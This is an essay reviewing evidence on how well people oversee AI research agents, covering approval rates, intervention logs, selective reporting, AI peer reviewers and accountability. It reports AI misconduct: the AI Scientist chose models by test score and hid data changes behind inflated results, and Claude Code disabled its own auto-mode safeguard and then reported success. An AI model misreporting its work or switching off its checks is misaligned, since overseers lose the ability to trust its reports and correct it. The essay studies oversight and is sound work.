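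Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected something. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. If the mix of reasons is the same for experienced users, they interrupt about 3% of turns to add context or correct the agent.

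Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches. Much of users' control therefore depends on the agent detecting when there is a decision to make. Research systems that choose when to pause have the same weakness.

Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get harder. Anthropic examined agents that other companies had built on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. These are upper estimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mislabeled actions with no human involvement as having some.

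These findings may be a poor guide to science, because programmers can run their code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects the move from approving to watching to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

### What a 3% rejection rate can mean

A low rejection rate can mean that a research agent's proposals are good or that nobody reads them. In a hypothetical example, one reviewer in each of three laboratories sees 1,000 requests from an agent and refuses 30.

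| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Laboratory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty requests | 32 | 220 | 10 |
| Faulty requests refused | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Sound requests refused | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Faulty requests among the 970 approved | 2 (0.2%) | 190 (19.6%) | 10 (1.0%) |

All three laboratories have a rejection rate of 3%, but the reviewer in laboratory A catches nearly every faulty request, while the one in B lets 190 through. To tell them apart, someone has to check a sample of approved requests. In a random sample of 100 from each laboratory, an auditor would find about 20 faulty requests in B and usually none in A.

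The error rate among approved requests is not quite enough to judge a reviewer by. Laboratory C's rate is low only because the agent rarely makes mistakes, and the reviewer caught none of them. The laboratory also needs to know how many requests were faulty before the review.

Anthropic measured how often people catch a planted faulty request, though it does not report how many ordinary approved requests were faulty. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The reviewer in laboratory B was given the same catch rate.

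The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People caught six that it missed, so for this kind of error, also requiring human approval would have added very little, raising the total to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to promote. The company's comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

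Users approve 97% of requests, and the experiment makes it likely that they approve many of these without reading them. It does not show that many of those requests are harmful. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, even a careless reviewer approves very few dangerous ones. The results also don't transfer directly to a research gate. A scientist there makes fewer decisions and knows the subject, but a flawed study design is much harder to spot than a command that deletes a database, and people can miss an error even when looking straight at it.

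### How often researchers have said no

A few teams have published lists of every time a person stepped in during a real project. One of the most detailed is in *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that planned and ran simulations of copper–zinc alloys, which catalyze methanol production. The agent made 13,679 tool calls over several weeks. People could send it guidance, or approve or reject its proposals at decision points. They could not edit its files or give it unrecorded guidance, so the log should be complete.

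The log contains 16 interventions. People set the research question, made three technical corrections, imposed one constraint on the method and changed the goal twice. The other nine were approvals at forks, where the study could go in more than one direction:

1. choosing which research proposal to pursue
2. adopting a uniform standard for the precision of the simulations
3. allocating computing time to the candidates that a fast, approximate model had ranked highest
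4. approving a check of that model against more accurate calculations
5. demoting the model to setting the order of the queue, after the accurate calculations contradicted it
6. accepting simulations that had levelled off without fully converging
7. extending the study from copper-rich to zinc-rich alloys
8. moving computing time from a low-priority calculation to a new series on formate, one of the molecules that form during the reaction
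9. signing off on the final claims.

None of the nine is an outright refusal. The eighth comes closest, because it took computing time away from a planned calculation. The sixth relaxed the convergence requirement, because 29 of the 50 main simulations had not met the strict test.

People rejected more through a rule than at the forks. Their constraint on the method removed all eight results with an energy shift above 0.5 electronvolts, a sign that the simulated surface had rearranged itself. Another agent, the Auditor, made the most important correction. The draft's central claim was that formate has opposite effects on two differently shaped copper surfaces. The Auditor pointed out that the two cases also differed in how much formate covered the surface. New simulations at matched coverage refuted the claim, and a person then approved its withdrawal.

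If people rejected forks as often as Claude Code users reject plans, nine approvals in a row would happen only about 1% of the time, so refusals seem to have been rarer at these forks. That could be because the Auditor had already removed the bad proposals, because the reviewer was lenient, or because people asked for changes before the log recorded an approval. Fei and colleagues, who did the counting, work for the company that built the system and report only one run.

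*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) reports no refusals because people had no step at which to reject a hypothesis. The agent was the sole researcher on a project to design an image-recognition network. Over about ten weeks, it tested roughly 100 hypotheses in about 150 computing jobs. A fixed rule kept each change that beat the current best design and discarded the rest.

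Safdar and Saadeldin list nine human interventions, including the original brief, a fix to stop the agent from repeatedly checking the job queue, access to the literature, and moves to harder benchmarks. Only the last intervention was an outright stop, when the team closed the project after progress had levelled off.

A few interventions can have a lot of influence on an agent's work. The team intervened nine times in ten weeks, and one of those interventions shaped a whole phase of the project. They told the agent to be bolder and gave it five example directions, and its later hypotheses included adaptations of all five.

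*Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a spatial statistics project needed only four human steering events across 74 sub-agent sessions. In one of them, after the system had completed a study on synthetic data, a human directed it to start again with real sea-surface temperatures. That second study became the paper's main result. Software also rejected some of the work, when a review gate failed the agent's hypotheses twice and sent it back to the literature.

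In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept far more authority for people. Their agent reproduced a published simulation study of Higgs boson decays and investigated why the simulated detector shifted the result. They first instructed it to audit the available material and stop before generating any data. After that, a person had to authorise the main simulation runs and any change to the analysis once the team had settled it. People also judged whether the agent's proposed tests made physical sense and chose which claims to publish.

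Gao and colleagues set out this division of authority for five stages of the work. The closest thing to a refusal is an instruction to reject ad hoc adjustments that would make the numbers match a known answer, but they don't say whether anyone had to enforce it. They list only the major points of intervention, not every message, so their account doesn't show how often anyone said no. They also did not record how much time people spent.

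| Project | Amount of work | Human interventions | Outright refusals | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper–zinc alloys (Fei and colleagues) | 13,679 tool calls | 16, including nine approvals | None listed | The system's developers |
| Network design (Safdar and Saadeldin) | About 150 jobs | 9 | No hypothesis refused; one stop to end the project | The research team |
| Higgs boson decays (Gao and colleagues) | 200,000 simulated events | Major points listed, no total | Not counted | The research team |

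The totals are not comparable, because each team decided for itself what to count. Fei and colleagues count the opening research question as an intervention, and so do Safdar and Saadeldin. Neither team had an outsider check the logs for interventions it had missed.

Researchers do refuse in other settings. HLER's gatekeepers apparently stopped at least about a fifth of its studies, and the oncologists working with Co-Scientist did not choose most of the drugs it suggested. But they were judging whole studies or competing candidates, while most of the decision points in the alloy project concerned the next step in a study that people had already approved. This difference resembles the one between plans and permissions in Claude Code, although a handful of projects with such different designs are only weak evidence of a pattern.

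### What scientists say they want

Scientists say they are more demanding than these records suggest. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2026, reports on interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many were happy to hand over time-consuming work, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and handling administration, but they wanted to be able to check what the agent had done.

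The institute groups their concerns under five headings: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. A correct answer addresses only some of these concerns. A researcher may also need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the requested method, and which files it opened. Some worried about tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Linking each claim to its source would not reveal this problem, because the missing studies would have no links.

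Several participants said they check AI answers against the original publications. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Limiting use is also a form of control, but an agent's logs would not show it.

These accounts are self-reported. Ai2 recruited the participants through a network from its earlier surveys, and people who agree to discuss responsible AI may be more careful than their colleagues. Ai2 also builds research agents, so it has an interest in what scientists will accept, though the interviews don't obviously favour its products.

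There is some evidence that scientists' judgement is valuable. Ai2 worked with researchers at Providence, an American hospital group, on AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for surprising hypotheses in data. Some of its hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense, and the system became much more useful once the researchers added their knowledge. It is less clear whether scientists can supply that judgement at scale. In *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a researcher reports that they and others already struggle to manage a handful of agents.

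### How often scientists open the evidence

The institute also has logs of how researchers use its tools. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed 258,935 queries to two of these tools from February to August 2025. One finds papers, and the other answers a scientific question with a report. Clicking a citation in the report opens a card with the supporting excerpts.

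The rate at which users clicked on evidence in the reports rose by 27% between their first and fourth queries. Haddad and colleagues take this to mean that people learn to verify claims as they get used to the tool. The increase is relative, so the rate could have gone from 10% to 12.7% or from 40% to about 51%. A click also shows only that someone opened the excerpt, not that they compared it with the claim.

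In the paper-finding tool, by contrast, clicks through to the papers fell by 24% over the same number of queries. Haddad and colleagues suggest that the result list gives experienced users enough context. These users may also have come to trust the summaries and stopped checking them. As with a low rejection rate, the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the log without a measure of how many summaries were wrong.

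The median session with the report tool lasted eight minutes, and generating one report took about two minutes. That left around six minutes to read a report with several sections and check its citations. Some people may have checked later, since half of the tool's users went back to an earlier report, typically after several hours. They could also have looked up the papers elsewhere, which would not appear in the log.

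Users gave a thumbs up or down on fewer than 2% of reports. These buttons are the closest thing in the data to a way of objecting, but they are much more limited than a process for rebuttal.

There seems to be no comparable public log of how often scientists overrule a research agent. Claude Code's records may already contain some of the necessary data, since Anthropic infers users' occupations from their sessions and scientists are among the largest groups outside software. But the published approval and interruption rates combine all users, so they do not show whether a biologist analysing data rejects more plans than a programmer building a website.

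## Why can a person inspect the work and still miss the error?

A reviewer can inspect the work and still miss an error because they have too much to read, see only the one analysis that the agent reported, trust the agent too readily, or have less expertise than the agent on the point in question. Other errors get through because nobody looks, which probably happens with many of the permission requests that Claude Code users approve.

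People missed errors in papers long before agents wrote them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little. A scientist who reads an agent's paper as carefully as an ordinary peer reviewer would probably miss most of its flaws.

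### More output than anyone can check

The Fully Automated Research System (FARS), from Analemma Intelligence, writes papers around the clock. Pal and Mueller (2026) report in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* that it ran for more than 417 hours from February 12, 2026, and produced over 166 papers. If each paper had 40 claims that took six minutes each to check, like the invented paper earlier, an expert would need four hours per paper.

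| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check all the papers | 166 × 4 hours | 664 hours |
| One reviewer working 40 hours a week | 664 / 40 | Nearly 17 weeks |
| Time FARS took to write them | 417 / 24 | About 17 days |

At this rate, a laboratory would need about seven full-time reviewers to keep up with one system.

Reviewers can save time by checking a random sample of a paper's claims, such as ten out of 40. If four of the 40 are false, the sample has a 70% chance of including at least one of them, but if only one is false, the chance is 25%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find careless papers, but it would usually miss a single mistake, even one that overturns the paper's conclusion.

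Scientists already spend a good deal of time checking AI outputs. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the US and the UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on these checks, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of seven hours is 105 minutes, which at six minutes per claim is enough to check 17 claims, or less than half of those in one paper.

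In the same survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said theirs had shrunk. Forty-four percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The scientists came from online panels, so the survey may include too many frequent AI users.

A growing backlog is only indirect evidence that errors get through, because most of the hypotheses in it are waiting to be tested by experiment, not to be read. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, but that they were probably plausible enough to be worth queuing. The danger is that someone builds on an idea before testing it. The essay *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* uses the term "validation debt" for the gap between how promising a line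 of research looks and how thoroughly it has been checked. In its example, an agent proposes five hundred candidates to a laboratory that can properly test five. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

### A map of which papers to read

When there are too many papers for anyone to read, a good overview might direct people to the right ones. Pal and Mueller built AIMC for this purpose and tried it on the first 103 FARS papers, each of which already had an automated review from PaperReview.ai. Its linked charts show the spread of review scores, which weaknesses tend to occur together, and how topics and faults change over time. About 76% of the papers scored between 5.0 and 6.0, a range AIMC labels "acceptable". Papers that scored below 5 more often had weak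 baselines, missing related work or too little statistical testing.

Another chart plots each paper's novelty against its impact and divides the papers into four groups at the medians, to help a researcher choose what to read. Papers above both medians are the first candidates for expert review.

Both measures are crude. Novelty is the average of 1 divided by the frequency of each of the paper's keywords. If a paper's three keywords appear 1, 2 and 4 times in the collection, it scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58. If they appear 20, 25 and 50 times, it scores 0.04. An odd name for a familiar method would therefore make a paper look original. Impact is the automated review score. If the automated review misses a fatal error in a paper with ordinary keywords, the paper will appear on the chart as well-executed but incremental work, which a busy researcher would probably leave unread.

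Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the reviews may compound. They also say that domain experts have not yet formally evaluated AIMC. No one has tested whether people who use it find more planted errors than people who read papers at random, though the experiment would be fairly simple.

### The analyses nobody sees

An agent can also try many analyses and report only one. HLER's early gates exist because, when there is no real effect, 20 independent analyses at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 100 have a 99.4% chance. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which lowers these figures, but a reader who sees only the reported analysis will still think the risk of a false positive was 5%.

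In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) recorded this kind of selection as it happened. They gave each of 160 agents one of four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state or whether coffee affects health. For each question, half the agents got a short prompt stating one belief and half got one stating the opposing belief. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and told none to aim for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

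Agents with opposing beliefs reached different conclusions on all four questions. Their results were almost identical in the first round, but the gap grew as they chose what to try next, and again when they picked the model to report. On the immigration question, the gap was 72% as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to break any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still reported opposing effects, though the gap was less than half as large.

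Reviewers with PhD-level statistical training then examined 40 of the reported analyses, with three reviewers for each. They saw a summary about as detailed as a published paper. For 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers found no major methodological error, although agreement among reviewers was weak.

These reviewers may have missed nothing in the summaries. Each reported analysis may have been defensible, and the reviewers saw neither the other 99 analyses nor how the agent had chosen among them. The study included no planted errors, so it measures how often reviewers passed the work, not how often they caught errors. It still suggests that reading the final analysis more carefully would do little about selective reporting.

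Some research agents have a similar problem built into their software. In machine learning, researchers set aside a test set and use it only once, at the end, because choosing a model by its test score inflates the reported result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) checked whether two research agents, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, follow this rule. They gave each agent sets of five candidate experiments, ranked by their results on training and validation data, then reversed the test scores so that the worst candidate appeared to have the best test result. The AI Scientist never chose the worst candidate before the change, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

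Another of their experiments shows how little a finished paper can reveal. They flipped 20% of the labels in a dataset, so no model should have scored much above 80% on the test. The AI Scientist reported 100% in two of its ten runs. It had used a subset of the data or made up a new dataset, and it sometimes didn't mention such changes in its papers. A reader who didn't know about the flipped labels would have had no reason to doubt the score.

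### Does the full record reveal the selection?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code of any study an agent carries out. To test the idea, they asked a language model to look for four faults, including selection by test score, in balanced sets of flawed and sound projects. They had planted some of the flaws themselves. The model was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites rates of 53.7% and 81.5%, apparently from a later version of this test.

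When the flaw was selection by test score, access to the logs and code raised the share of flawed projects the model caught from 32% to 67%, but the model also wrongly flagged 27% of the sound ones. If 10 papers in 100 had this flaw, the model would flag about seven flawed papers and 24 sound ones, and a person would have to tell them apart. Luo and colleagues did not test people, who could not realistically read the logs of 100 papers. Ding and colleagues' count of execution logs also showed that many developers don't release these records.

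A log shows what the agent tried, but not what else it could reasonably have tried. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value to measure how unusual a result is among the defensible analyses of the same data. Many agents with different beliefs analyse the question and record every model they fit, and software removes the models that fail an automated review. The m-value is twice the share of the remaining results that are at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction.

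For the immigration question, 4,392 of the agents' analyses remained. One human team had reported a strongly negative effect with an m-value of 0.03, meaning that 66 of the agents' analyses (about 1.5%) were at least as negative. If human researchers had reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% of all their results did, and 40% of their statistically significant ones. Building the whole comparison set cost about $100.

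An unusual analysis can still be the best one. If most agents make the same naive choice, a researcher who corrects for the problem will get a low m-value. The m-value also depends on the prompts and beliefs given to the agents, although a different company's agent and model gave the same verdict on 93% of the human results at the 0.05 threshold. Miao and colleagues did not test whether reviewers make better decisions when they see an m-value.

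### Too much trust, too little practice

When someone approves an agent's bad work, automation bias is hard to distinguish from ordinary inattention as the cause. In Anthropic's coding study, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command, but they may have been bored. In Brodeur and colleagues' trial, teams assisted by ChatGPT found fewer major coding errors than teams without it, but the assisted teams may have spent their time on prompts. The reviewers in the study by Miao and colleagues did not know that an AI had produced the analyses, so trust in AI cannot explain why they passed so many.

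A cleaner test would give the same flawed paper to two groups of scientists and tell only one group that an agent wrote it. No published trial seems to have done this, or to have measured how many planted errors scientists find in a complete study by a research agent.

Research on other tasks gives some reason for concern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as a gate does. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Few of these tasks resembled the review of a scientific study, and the experiments predate current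 research agents.

Scientists do not accept everything they get from AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise, which is where extra care should be most useful. They may have checked some of the other answers elsewhere and simply accepted the rest.

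Someone has to supply that expertise. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), retelling a feature in Nature, describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in biochemistry, used Google's Co-Scientist to look for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Before the system started, Pertl and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting its interpretation of the question. It had taken certain protein clusters to be the drug when they were the target, and had assumed that the clusters always activate genes when some do the opposite. Overnight, the system read more than 700 papers and produced 108 strategies, all of which would have answered the wrong question without the corrections. It discarded 107 of them.

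Someone with less knowledge of cancer biology might not have noticed the mistake. Scientists usually gain such knowledge through years of failed experiments and mislabelled data. Agents could now take over much of that work, and scientists who delegate it may not learn enough to catch such errors. This worry is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. A proper test would have to follow students for years and compare those who delegate this work with those who do it themselves.

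Proposed remedies for excessive trust aim to make people think before they accept an answer. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) warns of an "illusion of understanding", in which researchers feel they understand more than they do. It outlines a framework for evaluating whether its recommended practice improves verification and independent understanding. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* describes a habit of picking one of the next steps the agent offers. It suggests that putting the box for a different instruction above the agent's options, instead of below them, could weaken this habit. Neither paper reports results from people looking for planted errors.

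### When the agent knows more than the reviewer

A skeptical reviewer with enough time may still lack the knowledge to judge a claim. For example, an economist who can assess an identification strategy may not be able to tell whether the agent's code implements it.

In mathematics, software can sometimes close this gap. If an agent writes its proof in a language such as Lean, a program checks every step, so a person can rely on a proof they can't follow. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does. Most sciences have no equivalent. Ding and colleagues identified nine systems that feed their results back into further research without a person involved. Only one had an external check within that loop, and it predates language-model agents. They also cite a finding from work on ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent, that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct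 results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work.

Another AI system might catch errors that the reviewer lacks the knowledge to spot. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran a similar test with 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers, graded from subtle to blatant.

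| Who checked | What they checked | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Human peer reviewers, in earlier trials | Manuscripts | A quarter to a third |
| Worst single AI system (Litvak) | Psychology papers | 30 of 100 |
| Best single AI system (Litvak) | Psychology papers | 71 of 100 |
| All the AI systems together (Litvak) | Psychology papers | 93 of 100 |
| Three strong AI reviewers, subtle errors only (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*) | Astrophysics and machine-learning papers | 57% to 73% |
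| Two open-weights AI reviewers tuned for machine learning (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*) | Astrophysics and machine-learning papers | Under 3% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the errors differed. Still, the best AI reviewers found far more planted errors than human reviewers had in the earlier trials. They may also look in places that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One expert thought the human reviewers were very good and the AI was better only at checking the code.

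A high detection rate means less if the system also objects to correct work, and Litvak did not count false alarms. Combining the systems' results raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93, but it would also have combined their false alarms. Someone has to sort through all of these objections, and that person again has too much to read.

### Shared blind spots

AI reviewers can also make the same mistakes as one another. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a test in which nine AI judges made the same errors so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of missing an error. Nine independent judges would all miss it about once in 50,000 times (0.3⁹), while two would both miss it 9% of the time (0.3²). A reader who sees nine approvals could therefore be much more confident than the evidence justifies.

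Litvak's results are more encouraging about variety, because the systems' errors were only partly correlated and pooling the systems helped a lot. But the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. An agent that reports only one of its 100 analyses also creates an omission. AI reviewers may therefore all tend to miss the same kind of error that a human reader of the finished paper is most likely to miss. Seven cases is a small sample, though, and a reviewer with the agent's logs could find the missing analyses.

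Good writing can mislead AI reviewers too. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in one adversarial test, and that rewording a paper without changing its content also shifted their scores. If the research agent and its reviewer come from the same model family, the agent may write the kind of text the reviewer favours.

*Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality* argues for varying the evidence as well as the reviewers. A second model adds a little information if it reads the same record of the work, and more if it starts again from the raw data. An experiment that distinguishes between two explanations can settle which is correct. This seems right, but the paper gives no data to support it, and running an experiment takes the most time.

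The two benchmarks of AI reviewers tested the systems without human users. They do not show whether a person given the list of objections would recognise the correct ones, or would stop looking for errors the list omits.

### A research agenda for guiding agents

*Human-Guided Agentic Research* proposes to study the person as well as the agent. It focuses on people who are "blindfolded", meaning they could judge the work if they could see what the agent had done and why. It distinguishes them from the "outmatched" people in scalable oversight, a field that mainly uses weaker models to train or supervise stronger ones.

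In one first-hand account, a researcher running a safety experiment asked Claude Code to find a way to subvert its own auto mode, which screens the agent's actions. The agent reported success, and the researcher asked it to refine the attack. A few turns later, the researcher became suspicious, searched the conversation and found that the agent had simply turned auto mode off. The researcher had enough expertise to understand the evidence but had missed it in a long block of text.

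The agenda has three parts. Infrastructure covers accurate records of the agent's work that the agent cannot alter. Interfaces cover how to present those records so that a person can interpret them and act, and how many agents one person can manage. Frameworks cover the concepts and practices researchers need to reason about the agents' work.

Errors are probably hardest to catch in exploratory research. If an agent has a fixed target, a person can at least check whether it got there, but exploration may have no such test, and one early mistake can invalidate a whole branch of later work. The reviewer also needs to know which paths the agent abandoned or never tried.

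The faults people need to detect range from subtle incompetence to deliberate sabotage. Agents may also ignore limits without planning to deceive anyone. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its agents had sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

The agenda argues against relying on an agent to build a suitable display whenever a person needs one, because the display might hide what the person should see, by accident or on purpose, and a new layout each time makes the work harder to follow. The author accepts that people might slow research down, but expects their guidance to prevent small deviations from growing into larger errors.

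One reader objected in the comments that tools built around current models' faults tend to become obsolete quickly. The author answered that the aim is to learn the principles of good cockpit design, not to build the best cockpit. The same reader doubted that people would need special tools if agents became trustworthy and had good judgement. The author conceded that the case is weaker if agents become as capable and aligned as people, but doubted that this would happen soon or that anyone could currently confirm it. Another reader warned that a system designed to flag anything unusual could suppress the anomalies that lead to new science.

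The agenda's most useful proposal is to collect real records of agents at work, insert known faults into some of them, and measure how accurately people using different displays interpret what happened. Researchers could use the same records to test AIMC, m-values and lists of AI objections. The agenda describes these studies as future work and reports no results.

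## Who holds the veto, and who answers for the result?

When an AI agent's error gets past a competent scientist and into print, somebody has to explain it, correct it and perhaps take the blame. The person who approved publication is the obvious choice, but may have had no realistic way to find the error. The scientists Ai2 interviewed listed accountability among their concerns.

### The responsibility gap

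Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, argue that heavy reliance on agents can leave nobody fully responsible for an error. They call this a responsibility gap, and their argument has four steps:

1. Researchers who rely too much on an agent may stop paying attention, like drivers who trust a car's driving assistance.
2. Nobody can hold the agent accountable, because a machine lacks moral agency, the capacity to act on moral choices.
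3. The person overseeing the agent is not fully responsible either if they had too little training, did not know its limitations, or could not have checked the result.
4. Therefore, nobody bears full responsibility for the error.

Most testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a dangerous command, which is good evidence that people stop paying attention. Some philosophers would grant current AI systems a degree of moral agency, but journals and universities have no way to punish software.

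The argument is weakest on the overseer, where it groups together three very different excuses. A scientist can get training and read about an agent's limitations before using it, so ignorance excuses little. Being unable to check the result is a much better excuse. The argument also covers only the agent and its overseer, but the company that built the agent and the laboratory that chose it may share the responsibility.

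### Can the approver answer for an error nobody could find?

Eight months later, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock replied in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026) that the scientist who uses the agent must answer for its work. They hold a person morally responsible for an action if that person caused it, is a moral agent, and had a duty concerning it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop because a parent failed to supervise the child, the parent meets all three conditions. A scientist who lets an agent fabricate data is in much the same position.

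US federal policy allows a finding of research misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intent. Resnik and Hosseini have argued that using AI in research without reviewing its output is reckless. Resnik and colleagues concede that universities do not usually hold senior scientists fully responsible for their students' misdeeds, and they want clearer guidance on the difference between reckless and negligent use of AI.

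A hypothetical case tests the reply. An epidemiologist reads an AI agent's manuscript, reruns the code and confirms every number. The epidemiologist does not know that the agent fitted 100 models and reported the most striking one, or that the software deleted the other 99. The epidemiologist is a moral agent and caused the publication, but fulfilled the duty to check as far as anyone could, so the three conditions give no grounds for blame.

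Resnik and colleagues also argue that it would be morally indefensible for nobody to be responsible. That is a good reason to make sure somebody answers for each paper, but it doesn't show that the epidemiologist did anything wrong.

The reply works better if it separates blame from answerability. Resnik and colleagues say accountability after publication can include answering other scientists' questions, sharing data and code, and correcting or retracting the paper. The epidemiologist can do nearly all of this even if not at fault, though nobody can now explain what the deleted analyses found.

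Someone may still be partly to blame for an earlier decision. If the epidemiologist knew that the agent deleted its failed analyses, using it was careless. If the developer had promised complete logs, most of the fault lies with the developer.

A laboratory director who signs off on every paper that a system like FARS produces has a much weaker excuse for missing a subtle error. The director could not have found it, but only because the laboratory ran the system faster than anyone could check its papers. The comparison with the parent holds in this case.

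Hosseini and colleagues suggest appointing an "AI guarantor" in each research team to take responsibility for the AI's contributions. This would help if the guarantor had the logs, enough time and the authority to refuse. Without these, the guarantor would only be someone chosen in advance to take the blame. An essay on AIhub similarly argues that the "myth of autonomy" hides the human labour behind AI agents while exposing the people who do it to liability.

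### Disclosing, checking and stopping

The duty to disclose what an agent did, the duty to check its work and the power to stop a paper are easy to confuse, but a person can have one without the others. Suppose a doctoral student checks an agent's code and finds that test data leaked into training. The student has met the duty to check, but only the supervisor can stop the paper. If the supervisor submits it anyway with an accurate statement of what the agent did, the supervisor has met the duty to disclose, but the paper is still wrong.

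Journal rules deal mainly with authorship and disclosure. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several papers named it as a co-author. According to Resnik and colleagues, most publishers and journals have since banned the practice, mainly because an AI system cannot take responsibility for the work. Many journals also require every author to consent to publication, and Resnik and colleagues argue that only a moral agent can give valid consent.

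There is less agreement about disclosure. Resnik and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that scientists should disclose their use of AI, but no consensus on which uses count, how much detail to give or where to put it. They would require disclosure only of substantial and deliberate uses, which include most work by a research agent. The methods section would name the system, its model and version, and its exact contributions, such as whether it designed the experiments or only ran them. Readers would then know where to look for problems, but the scientist could write all of this without looking at the code.

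The authorship rules can also leave a paper with no eligible author. If an agent does nearly everything and a person only reads the draft, the agent is barred and the person has contributed too little. Resnik and colleagues would solve this by requiring people to contribute more from the start. A person could instead audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation late in the process, but this is a less satisfactory remedy. A journal that enforced this would be using its authorship rules to impose a duty to check the work. That would be hard to enforce, though, because an editor cannot easily tell how much of the work a person did.

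### Does EU law require a veto over research agents?

The EU's AI Act does contain a power to stop. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
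- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

These provisions make oversight possible but do not require the overseer to verify each result. Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not for scientific claims. At least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

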